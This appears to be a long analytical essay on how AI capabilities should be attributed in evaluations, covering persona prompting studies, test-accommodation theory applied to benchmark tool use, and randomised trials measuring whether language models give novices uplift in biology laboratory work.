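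The car and reading experiments used very different models, but the tasks may also explain why one role worked so much better than the other. The car score depended on vocabulary, which a role changes easily. The reading test only required choosing an option, and the prompt included the text containing the answer. Balog and Bakken got closer to the pupils' results by changing the scaffold so that the model first extracts a limited number of statements from the text, then answers using only those. This limit is harder to get around because the missing sentences are no longer in the input.

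The limiter comparison therefore fits some roles better than others. It also leaves out the tasks on which expert roles clearly improve the answers.

### Where a role improves the answer

Hu and colleagues also used MT-Bench, a set of open-ended tasks whose answers a language model grades from 1 to 10. Expert roles raised scores in five of eight categories, including information extraction (by 0.65 points) and science and engineering (by 0.60), but lowered the coding score by 0.65. One task was to write an email asking a supervisor for feedback on a financial report. With a writing role, the model added a subject line and listed the points for the supervisor to comment on, and its grade rose from 7 to 9. Hu and colleagues attribute such gains to format, tone and closer attention to what the user wants.

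The same explanation fits their largest gain on safety tests. With a "Safety Monitor" role, models refused 70.9% of harmful requests on one benchmark, up from 53.2% without it, so the role made an existing behaviour more frequent.

*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared prompts with and without roles on 1,140 open-ended questions. Prompts with roles did best on requests for advice and in fields such as medicine and psychology, where structure and clear warnings about risk are valuable. Prompts without roles did better when the user wanted an explanation of a concept from finance, law, science or technology. The paper concludes that roles mainly reshape answers and do not broadly improve capability.

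The experiment that is hardest to explain as a matter of presentation comes from Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*. They took real conversations in which users had given a chatbot a role, and made two versions of each request, with and without it. Both versions had the same task and the same explicit constraints, such as a word limit or a required closing phrase. The table shows how adding the role changed three scores, in percentage points of each scale:

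| Model | Expert depth | Complete, usable procedure | Obeying explicit constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | +19.8 | +13.7 | −24.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +18.5 | +12.5 | −27.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | +19.6 | +12.5 | −27.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.3 | +16.1 | −28.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +10.2 | −20.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | +3.9 | −29.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +1.0 | +3.8 | −30.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −4.7 | −17.0 |

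A language model judged depth and procedure, and a fixed program checked the constraints. The gains in depth and procedure remained after Ji and colleagues adjusted for answer length, which they needed to do because role prompts tend to produce more elaborate answers and graders may favour length. Gains also appeared when models from three other families judged a sample of 200 pairs, and three human raters agreed with the main judge about as well as they agreed with one another.

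In one pair, the user wanted a plan and Python code for detecting and preventing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in patients with brain or spinal cord injuries. Without a role prompt, the model described a generic prediction program. With the words "as a data scientist" added, it proposed ways to handle how rarely sepsis appears in the data and to explain each alert to clinicians. It also warned that giving a lot of fluid, a standard treatment for sepsis, can be dangerous after a brain injury. The answer's grade for expert depth rose from 1.0 to 4.2 out of 5.

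The warning about fluids shows that the role prompt changed more than the answer's style. But the prompt didn't contain the warning, so the weights must already have supported it. A plain request to consider how brain injury changes the treatment might have produced it too. Ji and colleagues compared the role with no role, but not with a request for the same kind of detail, so their results can't show whether the job title was needed.

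However, every model obeyed the explicit constraints much less often with the role. The role is probably worth adding for a hospital that wants a thorough draft for a doctor to edit, but a firm whose software rejects anything over a word limit may be better off without it. The same prompt can therefore make a system better at one task and worse at another that differs only in its formatting rules.

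There is no clear trend between how strong a model is and how much an expert persona helps it. Claude's lack of improvement and GPT-5.4's smaller gain in depth would fit the explanation that stronger models already answer like experts by default, but Llama-3.3-70B, an older model, hardly gained any depth either.

### What the persona might be

These experiments support treating a role prompt as a background condition that affects which of a model's abilities an evaluator sees. Some researchers think a persona is more than its prompt, in which case the capability could belong to the persona. The test here is whether "the physicist persona can solve this problem" means anything more than "the model can solve it with this prompt."

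Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds (2023), in *Role play with large language models*, recommend thinking of a chatbot as playing a part. Their example is the game of twenty questions, in which a human player chooses an object at the start. A model may not have chosen one, and if the user regenerates its final answer, it can name a different object that also fits the earlier replies. Similarly, the prompt "You are a world-class physicist" fits many possible characters, and each run develops one of them.

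On the role-play account, the physicist persona can solve the problem in the same sense that a surgeon in a film can operate. This is true within the story, whether or not the actor knows any medicine. Whether the equations are actually correct depends on the model and its input, so on this account the persona has no real ability beyond that of the prompted model. The account also gives a reason to report a success rate over many runs, since the same prompt can produce a better physicist on one run than on another.

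Under Anthropic's persona selection model (2026), a language model learns to simulate many characters during its first round of training, and later training makes one of them, the Assistant, its usual character. This could explain why low-knowledge roles have larger effects than expert roles. If the Assistant is already knowledgeable and careful, adding the word "expert" to a prompt changes little, while "toddler" calls for a very different character.

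If a skill belongs to a persona, it should appear with any prompt that brings out the same character, whereas a claim about the prompted model covers only the prompt that someone tested. This prediction may hold fairly well for refusing harmful requests or keeping a certain tone, but the evidence is less encouraging for accuracy. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, the best place to put the role phrase depended on the model and the benchmark, although moving the phrase presumably doesn't change the character.

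In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers (2025) asks what a user is addressing. His candidates include the model, a hardware instance (a copy running on particular machines), a virtual instance (a running copy that serves one conversation, wherever the computation happens) and the thread of conversation. The weights are the same on every machine, so naming the hardware adds almost nothing to a claim about ability. Naming a virtual instance or a thread adds more because each has a history. If a user explained an unusual notation ten messages ago, the model may be able to solve a problem in that conversation that it couldn't solve in a new one. Attributing the ability to "the model with this prompt and history" captures the same information.

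A conversation can also continue after the model that started it is replaced. Jonathan Birch has argued that the lasting companion people seem to meet in a chatbot is an illusion, partly because data centres in Vancouver, Virginia and Texas might each handle a different step of one conversation. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, reply that he should look for the character in the conversation, where the user and the model each anticipate what the other will do. On their view, the character can therefore persist even if several models produce its lines.

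Their argument relies on Daniel Dennett's idea of a real pattern. A pattern is real if it lets us describe something more briefly than by recording every detail. Keeling and Street hold that we can predict a conversation efficiently by ascribing beliefs and desires to the character, while predicting it from the underlying computation is infeasible. On Dennett's view, that is enough for the character to have those mental states. They don't argue that Dennett is right, and they say a simpler explanation can defeat the claim that a character has mental states. For example, when two people each voice a character in Dungeons & Dragons, the players' two minds explain the game better than four minds would, counting the characters' minds as well.

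If Keeling and Street are right, "the physicist can do it" differs from a claim about the prompted model in two ways. First, the character depends partly on the user, so a student who asks good questions might sustain a more capable physicist than one who doesn't. Second, the character can survive a change of model, though its ability may not. Suppose the provider passes the eleventh message to a smaller model, which keeps the physicist's name, notation and manner but can't do the next integral. The character may persist, but whether it can solve the problem still depends on which model writes the reply.

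## Calculators, open books and accommodations: how human testing decides what aids to allow

A role prompt can't supply the answer to a physics question because it contains no physics, but a calculator or a web search can supply part or all of it. The evaluator then has to decide whether the score still measures the model. Examiners have made similar decisions about people for decades. Their rule is to allow an aid if it removes an obstacle unrelated to what the test measures, and to refuse it if it does the work the test is meant to measure.

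### Constructs, accommodations and modifications

A test's *construct* is what its designers want to measure, such as knowledge of American history. A student with poor eyesight may score lower on a printed history exam than classmates who know no more history. Testing specialists use the term *construct-irrelevant variance* for score differences that come from something other than the construct.

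Three US professional associations publish the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which distinguish accommodations from modifications. An *accommodation* changes how students take a test without altering the construct being measured. According to the definition that Rodriguez and Thurlow (2025) quote in *Realizing Fairness Through Accessibility for All Test Takers and for Specific Groups*, accommodated scores should be comparable enough to pool with other test takers' scores. A *modification* alters the construct, so its scores may not be comparable, as Barbara Plake (2014) explained in a briefing, *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*.

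Lovett (2023), in *Testing Accommodations for Students with Disabilities*, separates target skills, which the test is designed to measure, from access skills, which a student needs just to take part. On a statistics exam, calculating a confidence interval is a target skill, while seeing the page and filling in small circles with a pencil are access skills. An accommodation should make up only for missing access skills.

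A skill that one test is meant to measure can be irrelevant to another. If a student asks for extra time on a certification test for a health profession, Lovett advises asking experts in the field whether speed is part of the job. He also warns that in practice nobody may know whether an aid has kept scores comparable, so he uses "accommodation" whether or not it has.

### Reading the test aloud

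A student who reads slowly may fail a mathematics question she could have solved if someone had read it to her, and reading it aloud does none of the mathematics for her. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on the Read Aloud Accommodation* (Buzick and Stone, 2014) found that this aid raised the scores of students with disabilities by an average of 0.56 standard deviations on reading tests but only 0.13 on mathematics tests. Students without disabilities also gained more in reading than in mathematics, though their gains were smaller.

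Whether a human reader should be allowed in a reading test depends on what the test is meant to measure. If it is meant to measure only how well students understand a text, the reader can remove an obstacle for a student who struggles to turn letters into words. If it is also meant to measure that skill, the reader is doing some of the student's work for her.

Education Week's *NAEP Provides Vehicle for Study of Read-Aloud Option* (2014) reported a dispute of this kind over the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a US test given to samples of pupils. Researchers led by Jamal Abedi gave its reading test to more than 2,000 Californian pupils. Some heard the whole test read aloud, some heard everything except the passages, and some read it all themselves. Hearing everything read aloud raised the scores of fourth graders with specific learning disabilities by 5.8 points out of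 33. The gains for eighth graders were smaller and less consistent.

Native English speakers without disabilities also gained, but less, and Abedi saw no threat to the test's validity. Cary Sneider, vice chairman of a committee that oversees the test's content, objected that "The test is on the ability to read written language." In material from the National Assessment Governing Board, which sets NAEP policy, the testing researcher Stephen Sireci said the aid might be appropriate for some students but would probably change what the test measures, so testers shouldn't combine the scores with standard ones.

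Two groups of US states developing new school tests, Smarter Balanced and PARCC, planned different rules on reading passages aloud to pupils. Smarter Balanced planned to prohibit it in grades 3 to 5 but permit it for older pupils, whose tests measured more than the ability to read a text unaided. PARCC planned to allow it, but with a note on the pupil's results that the score could not support claims about basic skills such as decoding and fluency.

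### Calculators on the SAT

The College Board first allowed calculators on its Advanced Placement (AP) calculus exam in 1983. According to Hack Education (2015), it banned them a year later because some students didn't own one, then made them compulsory about a decade after that. The objection in 1984 was to unequal access, not to calculators doing the calculus. An aid can be unfair if only some students have it, even when it doesn't change what the exam measures.

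The SAT began allowing calculators in 1994. Pitsch (1990), in *S.A.T. Revisions Will Be Included In Spring ’94 Test*, reported that the College Board's trustees had approved the change, along with mathematics questions that required students to produce their own answers.

A calculator can change what a question measures. Suppose a test asks which is larger, 7/13 or 8/15. Without a calculator, a student might compare 7 × 15 with 8 × 13, which requires some understanding of fractions. With a calculator, she can just divide and compare the decimals. *Optional Use of Calculators on a Mathematical Test* (Dorans and Lawrence, 1994) identified SAT questions that became unsuitable for this reason.

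They also found a problem with comparing scores from different editions of a test. Test companies often link two editions by giving both groups of students some of the same questions. If only one group has calculators, those questions may be easier for that group, which would make the link misleading. For the link to work, both groups have to answer the shared questions under the same conditions.

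A later version of the paper SAT banned calculators on about a third of the math, according to Texas Instruments' *Which TI Calculator for the SAT® and Why?*. The digital SAT allows an approved calculator throughout the Math section, according to College Board's *SAT Calculator Policy*, and the testing software includes a Desmos graphing calculator. Students who don't own a calculator can therefore still use one, which answers the objection of 1984.

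But the policy bans calculators with a computer algebra system, which can factor an expression or solve an equation exactly. The College Board says these can interfere with measuring the abilities the SAT is designed to test. It allows them on AP exams, where it says they don't cause the same problem.

The College Board's current rules changed the policy for students who owned computer-algebra calculators, though the Board calls the rules a clarification of existing policy. Texas Instruments' guide to the older paper test says that students could use these calculators on the calculator part.

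### Open books

An open-book exam requires a similar decision about facts. Suppose an exam for pharmacists gives 50 points for recalling doses and 50 for deciding what to do about patients who take several medicines. In the closed-book version, Ana gets 45 points for recall and 25 for decisions, a total of 70. Ben gets 20 and 40, a total of 60. With a reference book, each might get 48 points for recall. If their decision scores stay the same, Ana now has 73 and Ben has 88.

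Neither of them has become a better pharmacist. The closed-book exam gives more weight to memory, which matters if a pharmacist has to act before she can look anything up. Ben's result may be the better guide to work at a shop counter with a reference on the computer. The examiner has to decide which situation the exam should represent before deciding whether to allow the book.

Once she allows it, the recall questions no longer separate Ana from Ben, so she may want to replace them. She also has to set a time limit. If the limit is tight, a student who looks up every dose won't finish, so the exam will still favor students who have memorized the doses.

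### Who should gain from an accommodation

Researchers have tried to make the rule measurable for aids given only to some students. In 1994, S. E. Phillips proposed asking whether students without disabilities would also benefit from the aid. If they would, the aid may do more than remove an obstacle.

Let G_D be the average gain from the aid for students with the relevant disability, and G_N the average gain for other students. The *interaction hypothesis* in its strict form predicts G_D > 0 and G_N = 0. *Differential boost* requires only G_D > G_N, so other students may gain too. Writers don't agree on the names, and Rodriguez and Thurlow swap them.

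Here are invented average scores on a mathematics test:

| | Standard time | Extra time | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students with dyslexia | 52 | 64 | 12 |
| Other students | 70 | 75 | 5 |

These scores fail the strict test because the other students gain 5 points. They pass the weaker one because the students with dyslexia gain 12, which is 7 more. If only the students with dyslexia get extra time, the gap between the groups falls from 18 points to 6. If everyone gets it, the gap is 11. A student without dyslexia could reasonably complain that she scored 70 when the same extra time would have given her a 75.

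Sireci, Li and Scarpati reviewed the evidence for the US National Research Council in *The Effects of Test Accommodation on Test Performance*. They found more than 150 papers, but only 38 analysed data on the effects of accommodations, and 21 of those were experiments with random assignment. The results varied a lot, but extra time fairly consistently helped students with disabilities more than other students. Because the other students often gained too, the reviewers proposed revising the strict hypothesis. Rodriguez and Thurlow credit a 2005 article by the same researchers with the looser version, in which everyone's score may rise.

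Extra time can help students with disabilities only slightly more than it helps other students. In one earlier meta-analysis that Sireci and colleagues describe, it raised scores by 0.37 standard deviations for students with disabilities and 0.30 for students without. G. E. Zuriff reviewed five experiments and found that students with learning disabilities gained in 31 of 32 comparisons, while other students gained in half. He concluded that the evidence didn't support the strict hypothesis. But most of those comparisons used a reading test with a tight time limit, on which almost anyone would do better with more time.

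Some apparent support for the strict hypothesis is also doubtful. In one of the five experiments, 16 college students with learning disabilities gained significantly from unlimited time and 15 others didn't. Zuriff pointed out that anyone who finished within the standard 20 minutes couldn't have gained from more time.

Students with learning disabilities who took the SAT first in standard time and then with extra time gained about 38 points in mathematics and 45 in the verbal section. Students without disabilities who took it twice in standard time gained about 12 and 13 points, which is roughly the effect of practice and further schooling. Subtracting those gains leaves about 26 and 32 points for the extra time. A separate study estimated that 50% more time raised the scores of students without disabilities by about 20 points in mathematics and 10 in the verbal section. Extra time therefore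 looks much more helpful to students with learning disabilities than to other students in the verbal section, but only slightly more helpful in mathematics. This comparison is rough because the students with learning disabilities weren't randomly assigned to their conditions.

Access to extra time is also unequal. Lovett cites New York Times figures showing that 5.8% of students in the richest 1% of schools had a formal accommodation plan under US disability law, compared with 1.5% in the poorest 1%. If extra time helps almost everyone, families who can pay for a diagnosis may be buying an advantage. When an aid helps students in general, Lovett recommends asking again whether it compromises the skills the test is meant to measure and, if it doesn't, considering giving it to everyone.

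Buzick and Stone found the same general pattern for reading aloud, with both groups gaining on reading tests and students with disabilities gaining more. Abedi took the larger gain in his own study as a sign that the aid was valid. However, an aid can also produce this pattern by performing the skill being tested. A calculator on a long division test would most help the students who are worst at division, but the test would no longer measure division. Test designers therefore still have to decide what a test is meant to measure, even when an aid shows differential boost.

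### Humanity's Last Exam with and without tools

*Humanity's Last Exam* is a benchmark of 2,500 difficult questions intended to be at the frontier of human knowledge. Companies report scores on it with and without tools. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with web search, the ability to open web pages, code execution and some related features.

Code execution is roughly like a calculator, and web search is like an open book. But Mythos Preview's run with tools also allowed up to 3 million tokens of context, with compaction after every 50,000, so some of the 7.9-point gain may have come from the extra context rather than the tools.

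The table adds figures that DeepSeek reported for its own model, as listed in LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*, and older ones from Wizwand's *Reasoning & General on HLE*:

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8 | 64.7 | 7.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7 | 60.0 | 17.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.5 | 51.8 | 20.3 |
| GLM-5 | 30.5 | 50.4 | 19.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.1 | 40.8 | 15.7 |
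| GLM-4.7 | 24.8 | 42.8 | 18.0 |

Mythos Preview leads DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 by 14.1 points without tools and by 4.7 with them. The larger lead is the relevant one if the test is meant to measure what a model knows and can work out by itself, while the smaller lead is more relevant if it is meant to measure how often an assistant with internet access gets an expert question right, at least for a buyer whose tools resemble those in the test.

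The strongest model in the table gained least. One explanation is that a model that knows less has more to look up, as Ben did. This is simpler than the conclusion a researcher might draw from the same pattern in a school exam, which is that it shows differential boost and the tools removed an obstacle for the weaker models. The gains also aren't strictly comparable, because developers choose their own tools and DeepSeek's published results don't describe the tools it used.

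OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra has only a row with tools, where Astra scores 57.2%, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.0%, Claude Fable 5 at 63.8% and Claude Opus 5 at 63.6%. Mythos Preview's 56.8% was scored without tools, so comparing it with Astra's 57.2% means comparing a closed-book result with an open-book one. According to Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*, the official leaderboard excludes tools, and people also confuse scores on the full set with scores on the text-only questions.

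Even when evaluators allow web search, they have to rule out some of what a model can find. In Mythos Preview's tool run, a blocklist covered websites known to discuss the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 then read every transcript, and any answer confirmed to come from such a source counted as wrong. This is like allowing a textbook in the exam room but not the answer key. The right rule is less clear when a model finds a research paper that states the answer in one sentence. Finding that paper may be what a test of research skill is meant to measure, but a model that answers a chemistry question this way may have done no chemistry.

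### Applying the rule to models

The same order of decisions works well for AI. An evaluator can name the construct she wants to measure, decide which aids leave it intact, and only then run the test. A calculator is harmless if she is testing whether a model can plan a calculation, but not if she is testing whether it can multiply, because the calculator would do the multiplying. She should compare an old score with a new one only if both models had the same aids, as Dorans and Lawrence recommended for students.

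AI evaluators could easily copy PARCC's note. They could report a Humanity's Last Exam result with web search alongside a statement that it doesn't support claims about what the model knows without searching. Lovett calls it a problematic solution to mark a person's score as accommodated, and such a mark can reveal a disability to an employer or university. A model has no medical privacy, so its score can come with as much detail as readers want.

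Human exams, however, usually give the person a credential. A law graduate who passes the bar exam will use that qualification in offices and courtrooms the examiners never see. Lovett warns that a score earned with an aid may not predict performance where the aid is missing. A developer who builds a product around a model can supply the same tools every day, so there is less reason to test the model without them. Performance without the tools still matters to a buyer whose own product won't have them, or whose network will sometimes fail.

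Accommodations also depend on comparing people who have a disability with people who don't, and no such groups exist for models. When OpenAI complained that ARC Prize's Standard harness discarded its model's private reasoning, it was in effect asking for an accommodation. An evaluator could measure whether retaining reasoning helps OpenAI's models more than others. But OpenAI chose to train its models to rely on that reasoning, and a larger gain wouldn't settle whether performance without it is part of what the test should measure.

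There is also no agreed unaided state for a model. Students in a closed-book exam all have the same resources: memory, a pencil and usually some scratch paper. A "no tools" run still requires a prompt, a sampling rule and a limit on how much the model may write before it answers. Written reasoning works much like scratch paper, and a developer can allow one page of it or a thousand, so two models tested "without tools" can have very different amounts of help. People's conditions vary too, since ARC Prize's human testers had no scratchpad, but an examiner can describe an unaided person without first choosing settings like these.

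Finally, an aid can do more of the task for a language model than for a student taking the SAT. The College Board can preserve the SAT's construct by banning algebra systems, phones and internet connections, because students must still decide what to calculate with the calculators that remain. A language model's tool may do the entire task, as a chess engine does when the model only passes on its moves. The tool can also be another language model, so a weak model that forwards every question on Humanity's Last Exam to a stronger one and copies the replies will get roughly the stronger model's score.

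## A laboratory trial with novices: uplift as a relation between user and model

People who worry that AI could help someone make a biological weapon, or who hope it will help someone learn laboratory work, want to know its uplift, which is how much it adds to what that person can do. In the summer of 2025, a non-profit called Active Site spent eight weeks measuring uplift in a real laboratory.

### How to calculate uplift

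Let H be a kind of user, M an AI system, T a task and C the comparator, meaning whatever those users would have instead of M. If P(T | H, M) is the share of such users who succeed at the task with the system, then the uplift is

U(H, M, T, C) = P(T | H, M) − P(T | H, C).

Both terms must be measured with the same kind of user. Researchers usually assign people to M or C at random, because each person can attempt a task for the first time only once.

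Suppose the task is to identify the disease on a tomato plant. This invented table shows the percentage of people who get it right with each resource:

| | Library | Search engine | Older model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-time gardeners | 10 | 25 | 45 | 60 |
| Plant pathologists | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The new model's uplift for the gardeners is 50 points over the library, 35 over the search engine and 15 over the older model. For the pathologists it is zero in every comparison, because they already recognise nearly every disease that anyone could identify from a leaf. A harder task could reverse this. If nobody has described the disease before, the model might raise the pathologists' score from 10% to 30% and not help the gardeners, who wouldn't know which symptoms to mention.

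Researchers often report a ratio instead of a difference. The gardeners are 6 times as likely to succeed with the new model as with the library, but only 1.3 times as likely as with the older model. A ratio also doesn't show the starting point, since a rise from 1% to 3% and one from 30% to 90% are both threefold.

The choice of comparator can hide a large change. Suppose a developer releases five models in a row, and each raises gardeners' scores by 10 points over the previous one. If the developer compares each model only with its predecessor, it will never find more than 10 points of uplift, even though gardeners score 50 points higher with the fifth model than they did before the first. A fixed comparator such as the library avoids this problem, but it overstates what the fifth release adds while people can still use the fourth.

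Organisations use "uplift" to mean different things. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND uses it for any increase in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute has used it for studies of how bad actors might carry out harmful tasks. OpenAI rarely uses the word, and when it does, it means a change in performance from one model version to the next, which is a difference between two benchmark scores with no user involved.

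### Why uplift doesn't belong to the weights

The new model in the table has the same weights in every case, but its uplift is 50, 35, 15 or 0 points. The claim "This model gives 35 points of uplift" is therefore incomplete without the users, the task and the comparator. The user and the model together produce the success rate with the model, as with Martin's paired dispositions.

Uplift also depends on the software around the weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model. Fable has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, so the same weights can help a Mythos user with a task that Fable refuses. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Fable's predecessor, Fable 5, sent users to the older Opus 4.8 for a wide range of biology questions. On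 those questions, Fable 5's uplift came from another model's weights.

One objection is that the weights still explain why one model helps more than another. If like groups of users get two models in the same scaffold, with the same task and comparator, nothing else differs. This is right, and the comparator even cancels out:

U(H, M₁, T, C) − U(H, M₂, T, C) = P(T | H, M₁) − P(T | H, M₂).

But the weights explain this difference only for the users in the trial. Suppose M₁ asks patient questions about the plant, while M₂ gives terse technical answers. Gardeners might do better with M₁ and pathologists with M₂. The weights would help explain both results, but which model gave more uplift would depend on the user.

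As with a named scaffold, a developer can still make an exact claim about its model by naming the users, the task and the comparison. For example, it could say that the model would raise first-time gardeners' scores on this task by 35 points compared with a search engine, but that claim wouldn't extend to other users.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the Active Site trial. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main laboratory methods. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Everyone took a four-hour course on using large language models (LLMs). The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to an LLM group and 76 to an internet group.

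The internet group could use search engines, read forums and watch videos, but firewalls blocked AI tools. The LLM group had the same internet access plus the current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Neither group could ask other people for help.

The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together simulate making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had goals and a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group had produced them. Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered completion of all three core tasks as its main outcome.

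Four people in the LLM group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The measured uplift was therefore −1.4 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A rough 95% interval calculated from these counts runs from about −10 to +7 points.

Other results favoured the LLM group. It had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, most notably cell culture (68.8% against 55.3%), where it also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the four later tasks into 22 steps, and the LLM group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

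Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also ran an analysis that pooled the tasks. They estimated that LLMs multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the registered outcome. The ratio is also hard to apply to any one task. Multiplying by 1.42 would raise a success rate of 6.6% by about 3 points and one of 55.3% by about 23 points, but multiplying by the upper limit of 2.62 would raise the second rate above 100%.

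### What the result rules out

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with LLMs. In a companion survey, subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) expected 12% and 27%, an uplift of 15 points. The trial's results make an uplift of that size unlikely under its conditions. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* therefore claims only "some confidence there was not a large effect".

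The trial could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Given the internet group's actual success rate, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks. The result is therefore consistent with LLMs helping somewhat, making no difference or doing slight harm.

A large uplift in laboratory skill might produce a much smaller increase in danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift, if a later trial found one, with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

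### Bad advice or inexperienced users?

Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Forty per cent of the LLM group never uploaded an image, though a model might have helped them interpret what they saw. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, perhaps because a video shows a technique better than text does.

The models also made serious mistakes. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a co-author, 2026) re-examined one task using the LLM group's transcripts and laboratory notebooks. The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong ones, and only 29 went on to use a combination and a method that could have worked. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate in the hands-on part could be as high as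 41%, rather than the 21% that had made a lack of hands-on skill look like the main obstacle.

These counts cover only the LLM group. To explain why the two groups did about equally well, one would also need to know how often the internet group chose badly. Hong and colleagues found that both groups requested correct materials at similar rates, but the notebooks show that requests do not reliably indicate what people used.

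Bad advice also does more harm to novices, who could spend a week acting on a wrong suggestion that an expert might reject at once. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models avoid several of the 2025 models' mistakes and cope better with poorly written prompts. If so, the result may now depend less on the user's skill, and a repeat of the trial could find more uplift.

The trial provides little evidence about which users benefit most. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that the effect on cell culture depended on biology experience, LLM experience or nonverbal reasoning. But they could check this on only one task, and nearly all participants were novices.

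### Similar models, different tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) also compared novices who had LLMs with novices who had only the internet. Participants worked entirely on computers, on eight sets of biology tasks, for up to 13 hours. Ten people without a science background answered written questions, alternating between working with and without LLMs. Another 47, who had a technical background and could program, did longer problem-solving and coding tasks, usually one each.

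LLMs raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, an uplift of about 12 percentage points. Zhang, Knight and colleagues describe this as "4.16× more accurate", with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. At 5% accuracy, the odds of success are 5/95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.22, which correspond to an accuracy of 18%. Accuracy rose to about three and a half times its original level. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the 4.16 as if it were a ratio of accuracies.

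Both studies tested novices, used internet access without AI as the comparison, and offered many of the same models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The study with written questions found a large uplift, while the laboratory study detected none. The obvious difference is the task, since someone who has the correct answer has finished a written question but still has to carry out a laboratory procedure. But the studies also differ in other ways, and the results on the written questions depend on just ten people.

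Working scientists may find something similar. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

One of the eight task sets also suggests how much it matters what the LLM group is compared with. Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave both groups the key scientific paper for a long virology problem. The internet group scored 58.2% and the LLM group 53.4%. The researchers think that providing the paper removed much of what the LLMs could have contributed. This explanation is tentative because part of the instructions was missing and some models refused to help.

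On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in experiments, novices scored 5.1% without LLMs and 27.7% with them, an uplift of 22.6 percentage points. Experts without AI scored 22.2%. The 5.5-point gap between the experts and the novices with LLMs isn't a measure of uplift, because it compares different kinds of people. The experts' uplift is unknown because nobody gave them LLMs.

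### Tests of the model alone

A developer can run a question set on every new model within hours or days, but can't do the same with an eight-week trial. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to a post on METR's website (2026) by Luca Righetti, one of the trial's authors. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running.

A low score on such a test can be reassuring, because if evaluators can't get expert answers from a model even when they try hard, a novice probably can't either. Righetti says that companies could rely on this argument until models began to beat experts on most biology benchmarks. A high score shows that the model can produce useful answers, but it doesn't show that a novice would ask the right question, believe the right answer and carry it out. The Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*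 reports that the latest models working alone scored 55% to 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, about twice the score of the novices with LLMs.

A benchmark doesn't measure uplift just because it has a human baseline. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents, compares models with qualified biologists who aren't allowed to use AI. Its results could support the claim that a model does these tasks better than such a biologist, but not that it would help one.

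*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents the records from 20 real laboratory projects and asked what to do next. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the grading criteria. One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had relevant knowledge they hadn't used. An experienced biologist could supply such a hint, but a novice probably couldn't, so the model might be much more useful to the biologist than its score suggests. *LabBench* didn't test this with users.

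*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* similarly suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. It predicts that experts in the relevant field would mainly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. Trials could check this, but Righetti expects them to be much harder to run, because expert teams are hard to recruit and success at novel research is hard to define.

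A randomised trial can show that access to a system changed what people achieved. Its result applies to the users, systems, task and comparator in that trial, and the *Principles and Guidelines* warn against treating a result from one such combination as evidence about AI in general. Righetti adds that trials like his measure what a model can do combined with how well participants use it. They may underestimate what people could achieve with more practice or better tools. Hong and colleagues also caution against treating their result as a worst case.

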